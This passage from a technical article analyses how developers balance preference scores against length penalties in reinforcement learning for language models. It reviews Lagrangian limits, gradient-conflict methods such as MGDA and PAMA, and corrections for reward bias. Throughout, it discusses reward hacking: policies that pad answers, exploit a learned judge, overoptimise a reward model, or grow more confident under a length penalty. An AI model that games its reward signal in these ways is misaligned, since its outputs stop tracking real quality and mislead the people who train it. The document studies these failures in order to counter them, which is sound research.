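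All three versions of this factor stopped the long lists. Performance fell from 68.39 without a penalty to between 67.60 and 68.05 with one, a small loss on a metric that the long lists had inflated. The strictest version also made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the two milder ones.

### When only a preference score is available

Multiplying a preference score to penalise length requires a meaningful zero, which the score doesn't have. If a reward model scores a long answer −2, halving the score raises it to −1 and so rewards length. Adding a large enough constant to every score would make the same rule penalise length again, even though the constant carries no information about the answers.

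A condition based on a fixed minimum score has a similar problem, because preference scores can't be compared across prompts. Developers can avoid this by comparing each answer with other answers to the same prompt. But then one always ranks highest, even if all the answers are bad, whereas a correctness check can reject the whole group.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model, describes one such relative condition. Its reward model compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the shortest answers among those with top-tier scores can receive a brevity bonus. Weng and colleagues use a similar condition.

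Suppose that, in the invented example, an answer earns an extra point if it has at most 300 tokens and a preference score of at least 1.5. Only the thorough answer B qualifies. At β = 0.5, with no other length term, the bonus cuts the padded answer C from 43% of the output to 11%. The true reward rises from 0.85 to 1.11, compared with 1.06 if every answer of at most 300 tokens earns the bonus. But the concise right answer A gets no bonus, because the reward model scores it too low.

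If the reward model mistakenly gives the short wrong answer D a score of 2.1 instead of 0.6, D also meets the condition for the bonus. The bonus then reinforces the scoring error, raising D's share of the output from 37% to 52%. The true reward is about 0.55 without the bonus and 0.54 with it, so this single error removes the bonus's entire benefit.

Training can make such errors more common. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained against a language model's judgements learned to exploit the judge instead of getting better at predicting what people would say. A condition that uses the same judge would let those answers through. A developer could base the condition on a second judge not used for the main reward, but this helps only where the two judges make different mistakes.

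*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead tests rescaling rewards by comparing answers within a group. Using a learned reward model with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, it reports competitive scores with fewer tokens. This is encouraging for open-ended tasks, but an automatic score can't fully establish that the shorter answers are as good.

### Length rewards in developers' technical reports

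Several developers have described using length rewards in training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* says that outputs can grow rapidly when training uses the preference reward alone. It distinguishes this from reward hacking because most of the growth was in the reasoning, while the reward model judged only the final answer. The distinction is reasonable if longer reasoning led to better answers. However, some update rules can lengthen outputs for reasons unrelated to quality, as GRPO's division by length does.

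Besides the conditional bonus, Nano's training used a length adjustment that applied to every answer. Within each group, shorter answers gained reward and longer ones lost it, and the adjustments summed to zero. The reasoning and the final answer had separate coefficients. According to the report, the condition on the bonus prevents the model from learning to write short, low-quality answers. The general adjustment has no such condition, so it favours brevity in poor answers as well as good ones.

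*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same adjustment and bonus, with a 235-billion-parameter model as the judge. The paper reports that they limited the growth in token use without lowering quality.

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) found that no single setting worked best throughout training, so the team in effect adjusted the priority given to length by hand as the model changed. Both reasoning and final answers became considerably longer during reinforcement learning, so the team increased the length penalties in the part of training that used a learned judge. In the other parts, they stopped excluding overlong answers from the update. Alternately tightening and loosening these controls then improved accuracy while keeping answers shorter.

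Another approach penalises length only in answers whose reward is at or below their group's average. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a run in which such answers lost up to 0.25 points for excessive length. The penalty began at 32,768 tokens and reached its maximum 16,384 tokens later. If all the answers in a group earned the same reward, each was at the average, so even a group of fully successful answers could be penalised. The developers added a small general length term late in the run, and two of their other runs used no reward adjustments of this kind.

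Developers outside NVIDIA, such as Xiaomi with MiMo-V2.6, also use length rewards in training. According to *GDPO*, DeepSeek-V3.2 combines rewards for correct outcomes with length penalties and a reward for consistent use of language. These accounts seldom isolate what each length reward contributes.

### Setting a limit on length

A limit lets the developer state the priority in tokens instead of choosing an exchange rate between tokens and preference score. Training then has to find the exchange rate. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. For a limit on average length, the model maximises

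preference score − λ × (tokens − limit) / 100,

together with the usual KL penalty. If answers are too long on average, training raises λ. If they are within the limit, it lowers λ, but never below zero.

In the invented example, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 can be calculated for any limit. The unconstrained optimum averages 369 tokens, so a higher limit would leave λ at zero. Tighter limits give these results:

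| Limit on average tokens | λ that meets it | Preference score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.35 | 1.62 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.49 | 1.37 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Each of these policies is also the optimum under a fixed penalty with the same λ. The limit is easier to understand than a penalty, and it adapts if the reward model's scale or the model's answers change. But it doesn't protect quality. When a developer sets the limit at 100 tokens, the policy meets it mostly by giving the short wrong answer D.

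Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, apply this method to maths. After each batch, λ changes by

step size × (average tokens / budget − 1).

If answers average 3,000 tokens, the budget is 2,000 and the step size is 0.002, λ rises by 0.001.

One of the researchers' two changes to the standard method was to penalize an answer only for the tokens that exceed the budget. The standard method rewards the model for shortening answers even when they are already within the budget. Early in training, it made answers collapse to extremely short, degenerate outputs, and the accuracy reward fell sharply.

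Second, they set a maximum for λ, which ensures that a correct answer is never worth less than a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the length cost of even the longest correct answer must stay below 1. This requires λ to be smaller than

budget / (longest allowed answer − budget).

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a longest allowed answer of 4,000, the maximum is 1. This rule comes closer to giving correctness strict priority than a weight chosen by trial and error does.

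With a preference score, a developer can't calculate such a maximum without knowing which answers are right. In the invented example, A ranks above D only while λ is below 0.4, where the average length is 231 tokens. Any length limit below 231 tokens forces λ past 0.4. The scores alone don't show that this is a problem, because they don't mark A as right and D as wrong.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained the small reasoning model DeepScaleR-1.5B and tested it on four maths benchmarks. The fixed-penalty method in this table is Efficient-Reasoning.

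| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no length cost | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

LACONIC was more accurate than the fixed penalty and used fewer tokens at the two larger budgets. Accuracy fell as the budget shrank, so the developer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity. On a second model, a budget of 1,500 tokens cut the average length from 9,940 to 2,914 and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

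In the tests, answers averaged 2,462 tokens, above the budget of 2,000, and answers to AIME problems averaged 3,976. The limit applied to the average over training prompts, while the tests used different problems and allowed much longer answers. Some variation between prompts is useful because hard problems need more tokens, but a product that must respond within a fixed time would need a limit on every answer.

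The theoretical guarantee is also weak. The researchers prove that, with the cap on λ and under ideal training, penalizing only excess tokens lowers average reward by at most the budget divided by the length of the longest allowed answer. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a longest allowed answer of 4,000, accuracy could fall by up to 50 percentage points. They acknowledge that the bound is conservative, and the measured losses were far smaller.

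A developer can also set a minimum for quality and minimise length. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) sets a minimum level of performance and shortens the length budget as long as the model meets it. This prioritises accuracy more directly than a token budget does. The paper measures performance with a rule-based reward. With a preference score, the developer would have to choose a minimum average score, perhaps the base model's own, and a model could still reach it by exploiting the reward model.

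### Stopping before a reward becomes misleading

A limit can also address reward hacking itself if a learned reward tracks quality only up to some level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this level the proxy point. Beyond it, quality falls as the reward rises. Their method trains the model to reach each reward's proxy point and stay there.

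The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely a reply's wording matched that of a reference reply. The other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. To find the proxy points, the researchers trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. As each reward rose, measured quality rose at first and then fell.

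The proxy points found this way aren't necessarily right for training on both rewards, because raising one reward also changes the other. Here is an invented case. Suppose two rewards x and y are related to quality by

quality = x + y − x²/2 − y²/2 − xy/2.

Quality peaks at x = 1 if y stays at 0, and at x = 0.86 if training on x also raises y by half as much. The best combination is x = y = 0.67, where quality is 0.67. A developer who found each reward's peak separately, with the other reward at 0, would aim for x = y = 1, where quality is only 0.5.

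Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface that predicted quality from both rewards together. Its highest point gave thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which worked better in training than the separate thresholds. Thresholds 10% lower sped up early progress but reduced final quality. With thresholds 10% higher, the model pushed the rewards past the useful range, and quality also fell.

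The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to the base model while requiring each reward to equal its threshold. Its multipliers could become negative, so training could push a reward back down after it exceeded its threshold. A version that required each reward to at least reach its threshold did almost as well, but the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point. Maximising the rewards up to a ceiling was less stable and gave worse results.

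Both of the better versions outperformed ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The researchers had tuned those weights over ten runs, the same number they used to find the thresholds. The constrained method also remained more stable when they trained for three times as long. Fixed weights that suit one length of training may be wrong for another, whereas the multipliers keep adjusting.

These experiments are a favourable test of the idea. The researchers measured quality as an average of six automatic metrics, chosen so that pushing either reward too far would lower the average. They say this measure wasn't meant to model human preferences. One of the six metrics was the length of the longest reply, so the measure favoured length. The results show that limits help when a turning point exists and the developer can find it, but not how often human judgements of quality have such a clear turning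 point.

Finding a good pair of thresholds also requires access to the true reward, or a good substitute. The researchers reduced the computation needed by adjusting the thresholds during a single training run, but this search still has to evaluate quality repeatedly. They caution that few pairs were feasible in their experiment, so the search may have started close to a good one.

Moskovitz and colleagues kept the multipliers between −1 and 1 by passing them through a smooth function. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated their method with a learned reward model based on a language model, and found that the smooth function made the multipliers react too slowly, so they stayed high long after the model had met a constraint. It cut them off at −1 and 1 instead.

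A more basic problem is that standard proofs cover only the average of the policies produced during training. If training alternates between policies that average 100 and 300 tokens, the overall average is 200, but neither policy meets a target of exactly 200. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that developers can't simply average the parameters of large models to obtain the averaged policy that the proofs cover. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead seeks a guarantee for the final policy.

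The limit may also apply only to an average over answers. Safe RLHF, a method for training models to be both helpful and harmless, maximises a learned helpfulness score while keeping the average learned harm score below a threshold. A few very harmful answers can therefore pass if the rest are harmless enough. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter successors. One requires the model to meet the limit with high probability, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. Both still depend on the learned score, so a harmful answer that the harm model wrongly scores as safe can pass under either.

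## What should an update do when the rewards disagree?

Weights, conditions and limits change what training maximises. Another group of methods changes the individual update by comparing how each component of the reward would change the model and altering the step when those changes conflict. Some search for a step that improves every component, and others leave the model unchanged wherever the components conflict.

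### The smallest combination of gradients

The oldest of these methods is the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to neural networks that learn several tasks at once. With two components, let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients. MGDA considers every weighted average of the two,

d = c × g₁ + (1 − c) × g₂, with c between 0 and 1,

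and moves the model along the shortest one. The best c has a simple formula:

c = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / |g₂ − g₁|²,

rounded to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

To a first approximation, following the shortest average, d, never harms either component. A small step along d changes component i at a rate of d · gᵢ. If that rate were below |d|² for one of the gradients, shifting the average slightly towards that gradient would make it shorter, so d would not be the shortest. Both components therefore improve at a rate of at least |d|². If d is zero, the weighted rates of change add up to zero in every direction, so no direction can raise both components. MGDA then stops at a Pareto-critical point, which Sener and Koltun call Pareto-stationary.

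In the invented example, the update at the base model gives the preference score a weight of 0.66 and brevity a weight of 0.34, with length measured in hundreds of tokens. The two gradients almost cancel, so the resulting step is only about an eighth as long as the preference score's gradient. The step makes the thorough answer B and the short wrong answer D more likely, and the concise right answer A and the padded answer C less likely.

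With very small steps and no KL penalty, the policy ends up giving B 57% of the time and D 43%. The preference score rises from 1.33 to 1.40 and average length drops from 200 to 193 tokens. Both components improve at every step, but A disappears and the true reward falls from 0.71 to 0.69.

This endpoint depends on the units. MGDA improved both components at the same rate here, and length was measured in hundreds of tokens, so a gain of 0.07 points in the score came with a reduction of 7 tokens. If the developer had measured length in tens of tokens, training would have ended at a score of 1.43 and 199 tokens. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduced an alternative to MGDA, points out more generally that MGDA can end anywhere on the Pareto frontier and that the developer doesn't control where.

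MGDA also needs a lot of computation and memory. It runs a separate backward pass through the network for each component, so training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of components. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) emphasize the work of comparing the gradients, which they estimate at about 10¹² operations for ten components and ten billion parameters. That is a small amount, since a model of this size needs about as many operations to read 50 tokens. Storing the gradients is a more serious obstacle, because ten of them take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

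### From gradients to advantages

He and Maghsudi's method, PAMA, avoids separate gradients by working with advantages. For a single answer, training on component i changes the model's parameters by the component's advantage Aᵢ times a vector that depends on the answer but not on the component. The gradients of all the components therefore lie along the same line. This reduces finding the shortest weighted average of two vectors to finding the weighted average of two numbers that is closest to zero.

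As the weight moves from 0 to 1, the average c × A₁ + (1 − c) × A₂ takes every value between A₂ and A₁. There are three cases:

- If the advantages have opposite signs, zero lies between them, so the combined advantage is zero.
- If both are positive, the closest value to zero is the smaller one.
- If both are negative, it is the one nearer zero.

Before applying this rule, PAMA also replaces every negative advantage with zero, which He and Maghsudi say makes training more stable. An answer that is below average on both components then also gets a combined advantage of zero. The table shows three invented answers.

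| Answer | Score advantage | Length advantage | Equal-weight average | Closest to zero | With clipping (PAMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad on both | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.75 | −0.3 | 0 |

PAMA reinforces only the first answer, and only as strongly as its weaker component allows. It never directly discourages an answer, so the bad one becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one, or because other updates affect it through the network's shared parameters.

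The rule uses less of the data as components are added. If two components were unrelated and each was positive half the time, about a quarter of answers would get a non-zero step. With five such components, about 3% would.

### A zero step does not mean that no improvement exists

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but the proof treats the policy as a single probability. Their derivation also omits the average over answers, and they say the omission makes no difference. That is true for a single answer. If its advantages have opposite signs, making it more likely helps one component and hurts the other. But with several answers, a change in one answer's probability can make up for a change in another's.

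In the running example, all four answers have advantages of opposite signs for score and brevity, so applying the zero-step rule to each answer would produce no update. From the same base model, MGDA finds a step that improves both. A policy can therefore stop under the zero-step rule while both components could still rise.

Making the "bad on both" answer rarer would improve both components, but clipping sets that answer's advantages to zero. The convergence proof applies to the clipped objectives, not to the rewards the developer chose.

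### Three experiments with a reward for longer text

He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on pairs of rewards that always included one for longer text. They compared it with a fixed weighted sum and with a baseline they call MGDA-UB, after a shortcut that Sener and Koltun proposed. That shortcut computes gradients with respect to the network's internal representation of the input. The baseline instead takes its weights from the advantages, as PAMA does, but doesn't clip the negative ones, so it is closer to PAMA than to MGDA.

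The first experiment trained GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to write long and positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied one reward. The other rose with length from 0.5 to a maximum of 1.5. The largest experiment trained LLaMA-2 7B on Anthropic's conversations to give harmless and long answers, with a learned harmlessness score and a length reward that could reach about 29. These are the average rewards on test prompts:

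| Model and reward | Weighted sum | MGDA-UB baseline | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentiment | 1.62 | 1.47 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, length | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, harmlessness | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, length | 5.35 | 9.08 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA did best on both rewards, and the training curves are averaged over eight random seeds. But a review can easily be both long and positive, so this experiment barely tests serious conflict between the rewards. The baseline did worse than the weighted sum on both rewards, which suggests that choosing the value closest to zero was not enough by itself. A weighted sum with the same clipping would have shown how much of PAMA's gain came from clipping alone.

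On LLaMA-2, PAMA had the lowest length reward of the three methods, which contradicts He and Maghsudi's claim that it effectively optimised both rewards. Converted back into response length, the averages are about 440 for PAMA, 749 for the weighted sum and 1,272 for the baseline. PAMA traded length for harmlessness, and part of its higher harmlessness score may come from its shorter answers, which have less room for harmful content.

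The middle experiment rewarded humour and length in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, and its results appear only as curves. PAMA raised both rewards. The weighted sum raised length, but humour improved only slightly before levelling off. With the baseline method, both rewards fell. The covariance formula of Ichihara and colleagues would predict the weighted sum's small gain in humour if length varied much more than the humour score. The length reward could again reach about 29, so giving it a smaller weight might have helped. This experiment and the one on LLaMA-2 each used a single seed.

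None of the three experiments checked quality independently. The same classifiers, reward models and length formulas that trained the policies also evaluated them, so a repetitive review full of praise could score well on both sentiment and length. The experiments show that PAMA can raise the rewards it trains on, sometimes both at once, but they don't show that the text improved.

MGDA's computational demands are also a weaker reason to avoid it here than in a full-scale training run. GPT-2 is small enough to make computing two complete gradients practical. For LLaMA-2, He and Maghsudi used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the network, so each gradient contained far fewer than seven billion numbers.

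### Dropping only the conflicting answers

GD²PO, the method of Liu, Liu and colleagues, also gives a zero step to answers where the components disagree, but it keeps the negative advantages. Of the three invented answers, its strict filter would drop only the mixed one. GD²PO would reinforce the good answer and discourage the bad one, using the weighted sum of the advantages instead of the smallest.

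The strict filter discards an answer even when the rewards disagree only slightly. An answer with advantages of 2.0 and −0.1 would get no update, although it is excellent on one component and close to average on the other. The softer filter keeps an answer if the ratio introduced earlier exceeds a chosen threshold. For this answer, the ratio is 1.9/2.1, or about 0.90.

GD²PO then reduces the step for prompts on which few answers survive. If two of eight answers remain, it multiplies their combined update by a quarter, because an average of two noisy updates is less reliable than an average of eight. Liu, Liu and colleagues derive this from a simplified model in which the surviving updates are roughly independent, and they call the analysis heuristic.

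They report better results than GRPO and GDPO on calling software tools and on balancing helpfulness with safety. However, the filter removes the hardest trade-offs from training. If every good answer to a prompt has to be long, a brevity reward will conflict with the preference score for all of those answers, and the model will learn little about that prompt.

### Correcting a weighted update

The zero-step rule doesn't let a developer favor one component. The conflict-averse method does, because it starts from g₀, the gradient of the weighted sum. Among all steps that differ from g₀ by at most a fraction c of its length, it picks the one that makes the smallest gain among the components as large as possible. The resulting step is g₀ plus a correction, which is a mixture of the components' gradients.

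Chen, Li and colleagues adapted this method for RACO, which trains on preference losses without a reward model. Each component has its own labelled pairs of answers, and its loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer in each pair more strongly than the base model does. They found that the correction could too strongly favour a component to which the user had given a low weight, so RACO limits each component's coefficient in the correction to that component's weight.

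In a small calculation in the paper's appendix, two objectives favor opposite answers on two prompts, and the user gives them weights of 5% and 95%. The unclipped correction assigns 69% to the first objective, and clipping reduces that to 5%.

| Update | Losses after 1 step (5%, 95%) | Losses after 100 steps (5%, 95%) | Weighted loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.47, 0.37 | 2.87, 0.06 | 0.20 |
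| Conflict-averse, unclipped | 1.39, 0.39 | 1.77, 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Conflict-averse, clipped | 1.51, 0.33 | 2.19, 0.12 | 0.22 |

The losses started at 1.41 and 0.41. Only the unclipped method lowered both in the first step. Clipping raised the low-weight loss more than the plain weighted sum did, because the clipped correction pointed almost the same way as the weighted gradient and so mainly lengthened the step. After 100 steps, all three methods had raised the low-weight loss. The plain weighted sum had the lowest weighted loss, although Chen, Li and colleagues present the example as evidence that clipping makes faster progress than the unclipped method.

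Clipping therefore follows the user's weights but gives up the original aim of protecting the component that gains least. Accordingly, the convergence theorem shows that RACO approaches points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, and every such point is Pareto-stationary. Ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss has the same guarantee. RACO may reach a different and perhaps better point, but the theorem does not show that it will. The theorem also does not cover training on small batches, as the paper acknowledges.

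The experiments offer more support. Besides measuring margins on existing Reddit summaries, Chen, Li and colleagues trained for quality and faithfulness to the source, then had two separate models score new summaries of 2,000 posts. The results, plotted as curves, favoured RACO over a weighted sum and AMoPO, another method that trains without a reward model. RACO's advantage was largest when the weights were unequal.

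On the safety task, GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against those of the same two rivals, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO's win rates ranged from 53% to 77% across eight comparisons. With equal weights, its win rate fell below 50% in three of eight. Every reported percentage matches a whole number of wins out of 166. If that is the sample size, win rates between about 42% and 58% are hard to tell from chance, and roughly half of the results fall in that range.

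RACO also avoids one route to reward hacking, because the policy never searches for new answers that a learned score overrates. It still learns any bias in the labels, including any bias towards length.

### Protecting the more important component

Another way to respect priorities is to remove from a less important gradient the part that would interfere with a more important one. If the preference score comes first in the running example, removing the part of the brevity gradient that lies along the score's gradient leaves about 19% of its magnitude. To a first approximation, a step along the remainder shortens answers without changing the score.

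In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in a method for extracting and explaining technical terms on shopping pages. They order the gradients by priority, construct perpendicular directions from them, and rebuild the update by expressing the summed gradient in those directions. As their formulas stand, this by itself leaves the summed gradient unchanged, because it already lies in the space those directions span.

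Most of the improvement seems to come from the next step, which limits the update along each direction to the range spanned by a set of extra gradients. The method computes these gradients from prompts that explicitly ask for complete, accurate or well-covered output. In tests on 1,000 products, adding the perpendicular directions to GRPO raised completeness from 59.6% to 63.6% but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 61.2%. Adding the limits alone gave 90.2% and 72.8%, and using both gave 93.4% and 74.6%. These results are evidence for limiting updates, but only weak evidence for resolving conflict by projection.

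### Two components can agree and both be wrong

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation methods, warns that a solution can be Pareto-optimal and still be unacceptable on a critical task. In the running example, always giving the short wrong answer D is on the frontier between score and brevity, because no policy gives shorter answers, but it earns a true reward of zero. Always giving the concise right answer A earns 1.0, yet it is off the frontier. A method that moves towards the frontier can therefore move away from the better policy.

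Agreement between the components is no safer. Suppose the developer rewards longer text, as He and Maghsudi did, alongside the preference score. In a group that holds each of the four answers once, PAMA's rule gives these combined advantages:

| Answer | Score advantage | Length advantage | PAMA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, concise and right | −0.69 | −0.59 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B, long and thorough | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
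| C, padded | 1.28 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 0.5 |
| D, short and wrong | −1.22 | −1.18 | 0 | 0 |

The two components agree on every answer, and the update pushes the padded answer more than four times as hard as the thorough one. Always giving C is now the only policy on the frontier, since C has both the highest score and the greatest length. That policy's true reward is 0.5, below the base model's 0.71.

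Agreement is useful evidence when the components measure the same thing and make different mistakes. If two judges of quality each approve a bad answer 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both approve it only 4% of the time. If they make the same errors, both approve it 20% of the time. A preference score and a length reward meet neither condition, because length doesn't measure quality and the score's errors often favour the same long answers as the length reward. Disagreement also doesn't show that an answer is bad. A zero step leaves such an answer roughly as likely as it was, so the current policy becomes the default.

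## Does penalising length remove the exploit or move it?

Penalising length can also change traits that correlate with length. If a model's short answers tend to sound more certain, a reward for brevity will make the model sound more certain. Lamparth and colleagues study a failure of this kind, which they call reward bias substitution, where a developer corrects one bias in the reward and the trained policy exploits another. They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably distinguish this failure from a successful correction.

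### Subtracting one feature from the score

A feature is any measurable property of an answer, such as its length, how confident it sounds or whether it sides with the user. To correct the preference score for one feature, a developer starts with a fixed set of scored answers, the audit distribution. A linear regression over those answers gives each feature a weight, which measures how much the score rises with that feature when the others stay the same. The correction then subtracts one feature's contribution:

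corrected score = preference score − weight of length × length.

Repeating the regression on the corrected score gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. A test for length bias on the same answers will therefore pass whatever happens in training. ODIN and similar designs have the same aim but use more elaborate methods. The penalty λ has the same form as the regression correction, except that the developer picks the weight by hand.

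The trained policy depends on the base model's answers, which may differ from the audit answers. By the covariance rule that Shapira and colleagues proved, removing a length term with weight w from the reward changes the average of any other feature g by about

−w × Cov(g, length) / β,

with the covariance taken over the base model's answers. If longer answers sound less confident, the covariance is negative and average confidence rises. The reward model's own attitude to confidence doesn't appear in the formula, so confidence can rise even if the score ignores it.

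### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues compare the optimal policies under the original and corrected scores at the same β. They classify the correction by how it changes the true reward and the averages of other features that should be irrelevant to quality.

| True reward | Other such features stay the same | Another such feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
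| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is the easiest to mistake for a clean one, because the answers do get better overall while a new bias grows.

Whether a result is called overcorrection or harmful substitution depends on which features the developer tracks. In the invented example, removing the whole linear relation between score and length made the short wrong answer D more common and lowered the true reward. A developer who tracks only length would call this overcorrection. If D is also the only one of the four answers without a caveat, a developer who tracks both length and caveats would call the same result harmful substitution.

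Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too large or because length carries real information about quality that no correction should remove. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying smaller corrections to find out which. In the example, subtracting 0.35 points per 100 tokens gives a higher true reward than subtracting the full 0.48 or nothing, so the size of the correction was at least part of the problem.

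Different audit answers could have produced that smaller correction, since 0.35 is the regression weight over the answers of the policy trained without a penalty. The same procedure therefore lowers the true reward with one audit set and raises it with the other. Lamparth and colleagues treat this sensitivity to the audit distribution as a failure in its own right.

### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the question

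In their main theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the audit answers alone can always separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them. It holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit answer.

The proof varies only the base model and keeps the audit answers, the score, the correction, the true reward and β fixed. The invented example can show the same thing. In this table, the audit answers are always the original mix of A, B, C and D, and the correction is always 0.48 points per 100 tokens. Each row is a different base model, and the arrows run from the optimal policy under the original score to the optimal policy under the corrected score.

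| Base probabilities of A, B, C, D | True reward | Answers without a caveat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40, 0 | 0.66 → 0.97 | 0% → 0% | Success |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.2% → 5% | Contaminated success |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.78 | 3% → 28% | Harmful substitution |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 | 1.17 → 1.11 | 0% → 0% | Overcorrection |

Every test on the audit answers gives the same result in all four rows. The correction helps a base model that often pads its answers and rarely gives the short wrong one. It hurts a base model that already chooses only between the concise and the thorough answer, because the original score ranks those two correctly and the correction reduces the better one's lead.

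The paper's construction uses three normally distributed features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The score is the sum of all three, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction deletes length from the score. The covariance rule is exact here, so the correction changes average confidence by −Cov(confidence, length)/β and average true reward by −Cov(quality, length)/β. Both covariances are properties of the base model and can be chosen freely, so the construction can produce each outcome. For example, if the base model's longer answers tend to be better and less confident, deleting length lowers quality and raises confidence, which is harmful substitution.

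The theorem shows that such base models exist, but not how often a good audit result misleads a developer in practice. If the audit answers come from the base model itself, a developer could in principle reweight them by exp(R/β) to calculate how the trained policy would behave. This would rarely work with realistic settings. At β = 0.02, which Lamparth and colleagues used in their training runs, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of an answer by about 5 × 10²¹, so the estimate would depend on answers too rare to appear in any sample.

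A second theorem shows that the developer can always classify the outcome if they also have answers from the policies trained with and without the correction. The proof is short because the classes are defined by averages over those answers. The theorem assumes that the developer can measure the true reward and has listed every irrelevant feature that might shift, both of which are difficult. Testing trained policies is also not enough if the test reports only one number. Length-controlled AlpacaEval compares the answers of trained models, but a developer can't tell from a win rate whether those answers have become more confident or more flattering.

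### Identical rankings and different policies

Many benchmarks check only which of two answers a reward model ranks higher. Corrections usually also change the size of the score differences, which these benchmarks miss. In the invented example, subtracting the length term cuts the standard deviation of the score over the base model's answers from 0.68 to 0.14. If β stays the same, the corrected score then influences training much less than the original did.

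Multiplying the corrected scores by 4.75 restores their original spread without changing any ranking. The optimal policy's true reward then rises from 0.78 to 1.05, above the 0.85 it reached without any correction, and the share of D falls from 28% to 11%. Most of the harm in this case therefore came from reducing the spread of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to report the scale of the reward before and after a correction, and they define a version of the correction that keeps the scale constant.

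### The experiment with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution in the Llama-3.2-3B runs mentioned earlier, where a length penalty lowered accuracy on open factual questions. They trained for 600 steps on UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts, and used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model for the preference score. The table compares runs with no penalty to runs at λ = 8, the strongest of the three settings.

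| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The open factual questions came from TriviaQA and the multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Accuracy held steady on the multiple-choice questions. The third row gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The penalty didn't significantly change how often the model deferred to a user's opinion.

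With the length penalty, answers became about a sixth shorter, but the model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on TriviaQA and became slightly more confident. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence both stayed at the base model's level. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence, at least for this model and reward model.

The evidence that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues expect such a shift because a length penalty discourages hedging, and hedging affects how confident an answer seems to a reward model. But hedges also take up tokens, so the penalty would remove some of them even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score. Runs at three values of λ can't distinguish these explanations, but a run with a score that ignores confidence could. Under the paper's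 classification, any shift in an irrelevant feature counts as substitution, whichever explanation is right. The difference matters to developers because retraining the reward model to score caveats more highly would help only if the reward model was part of the cause.

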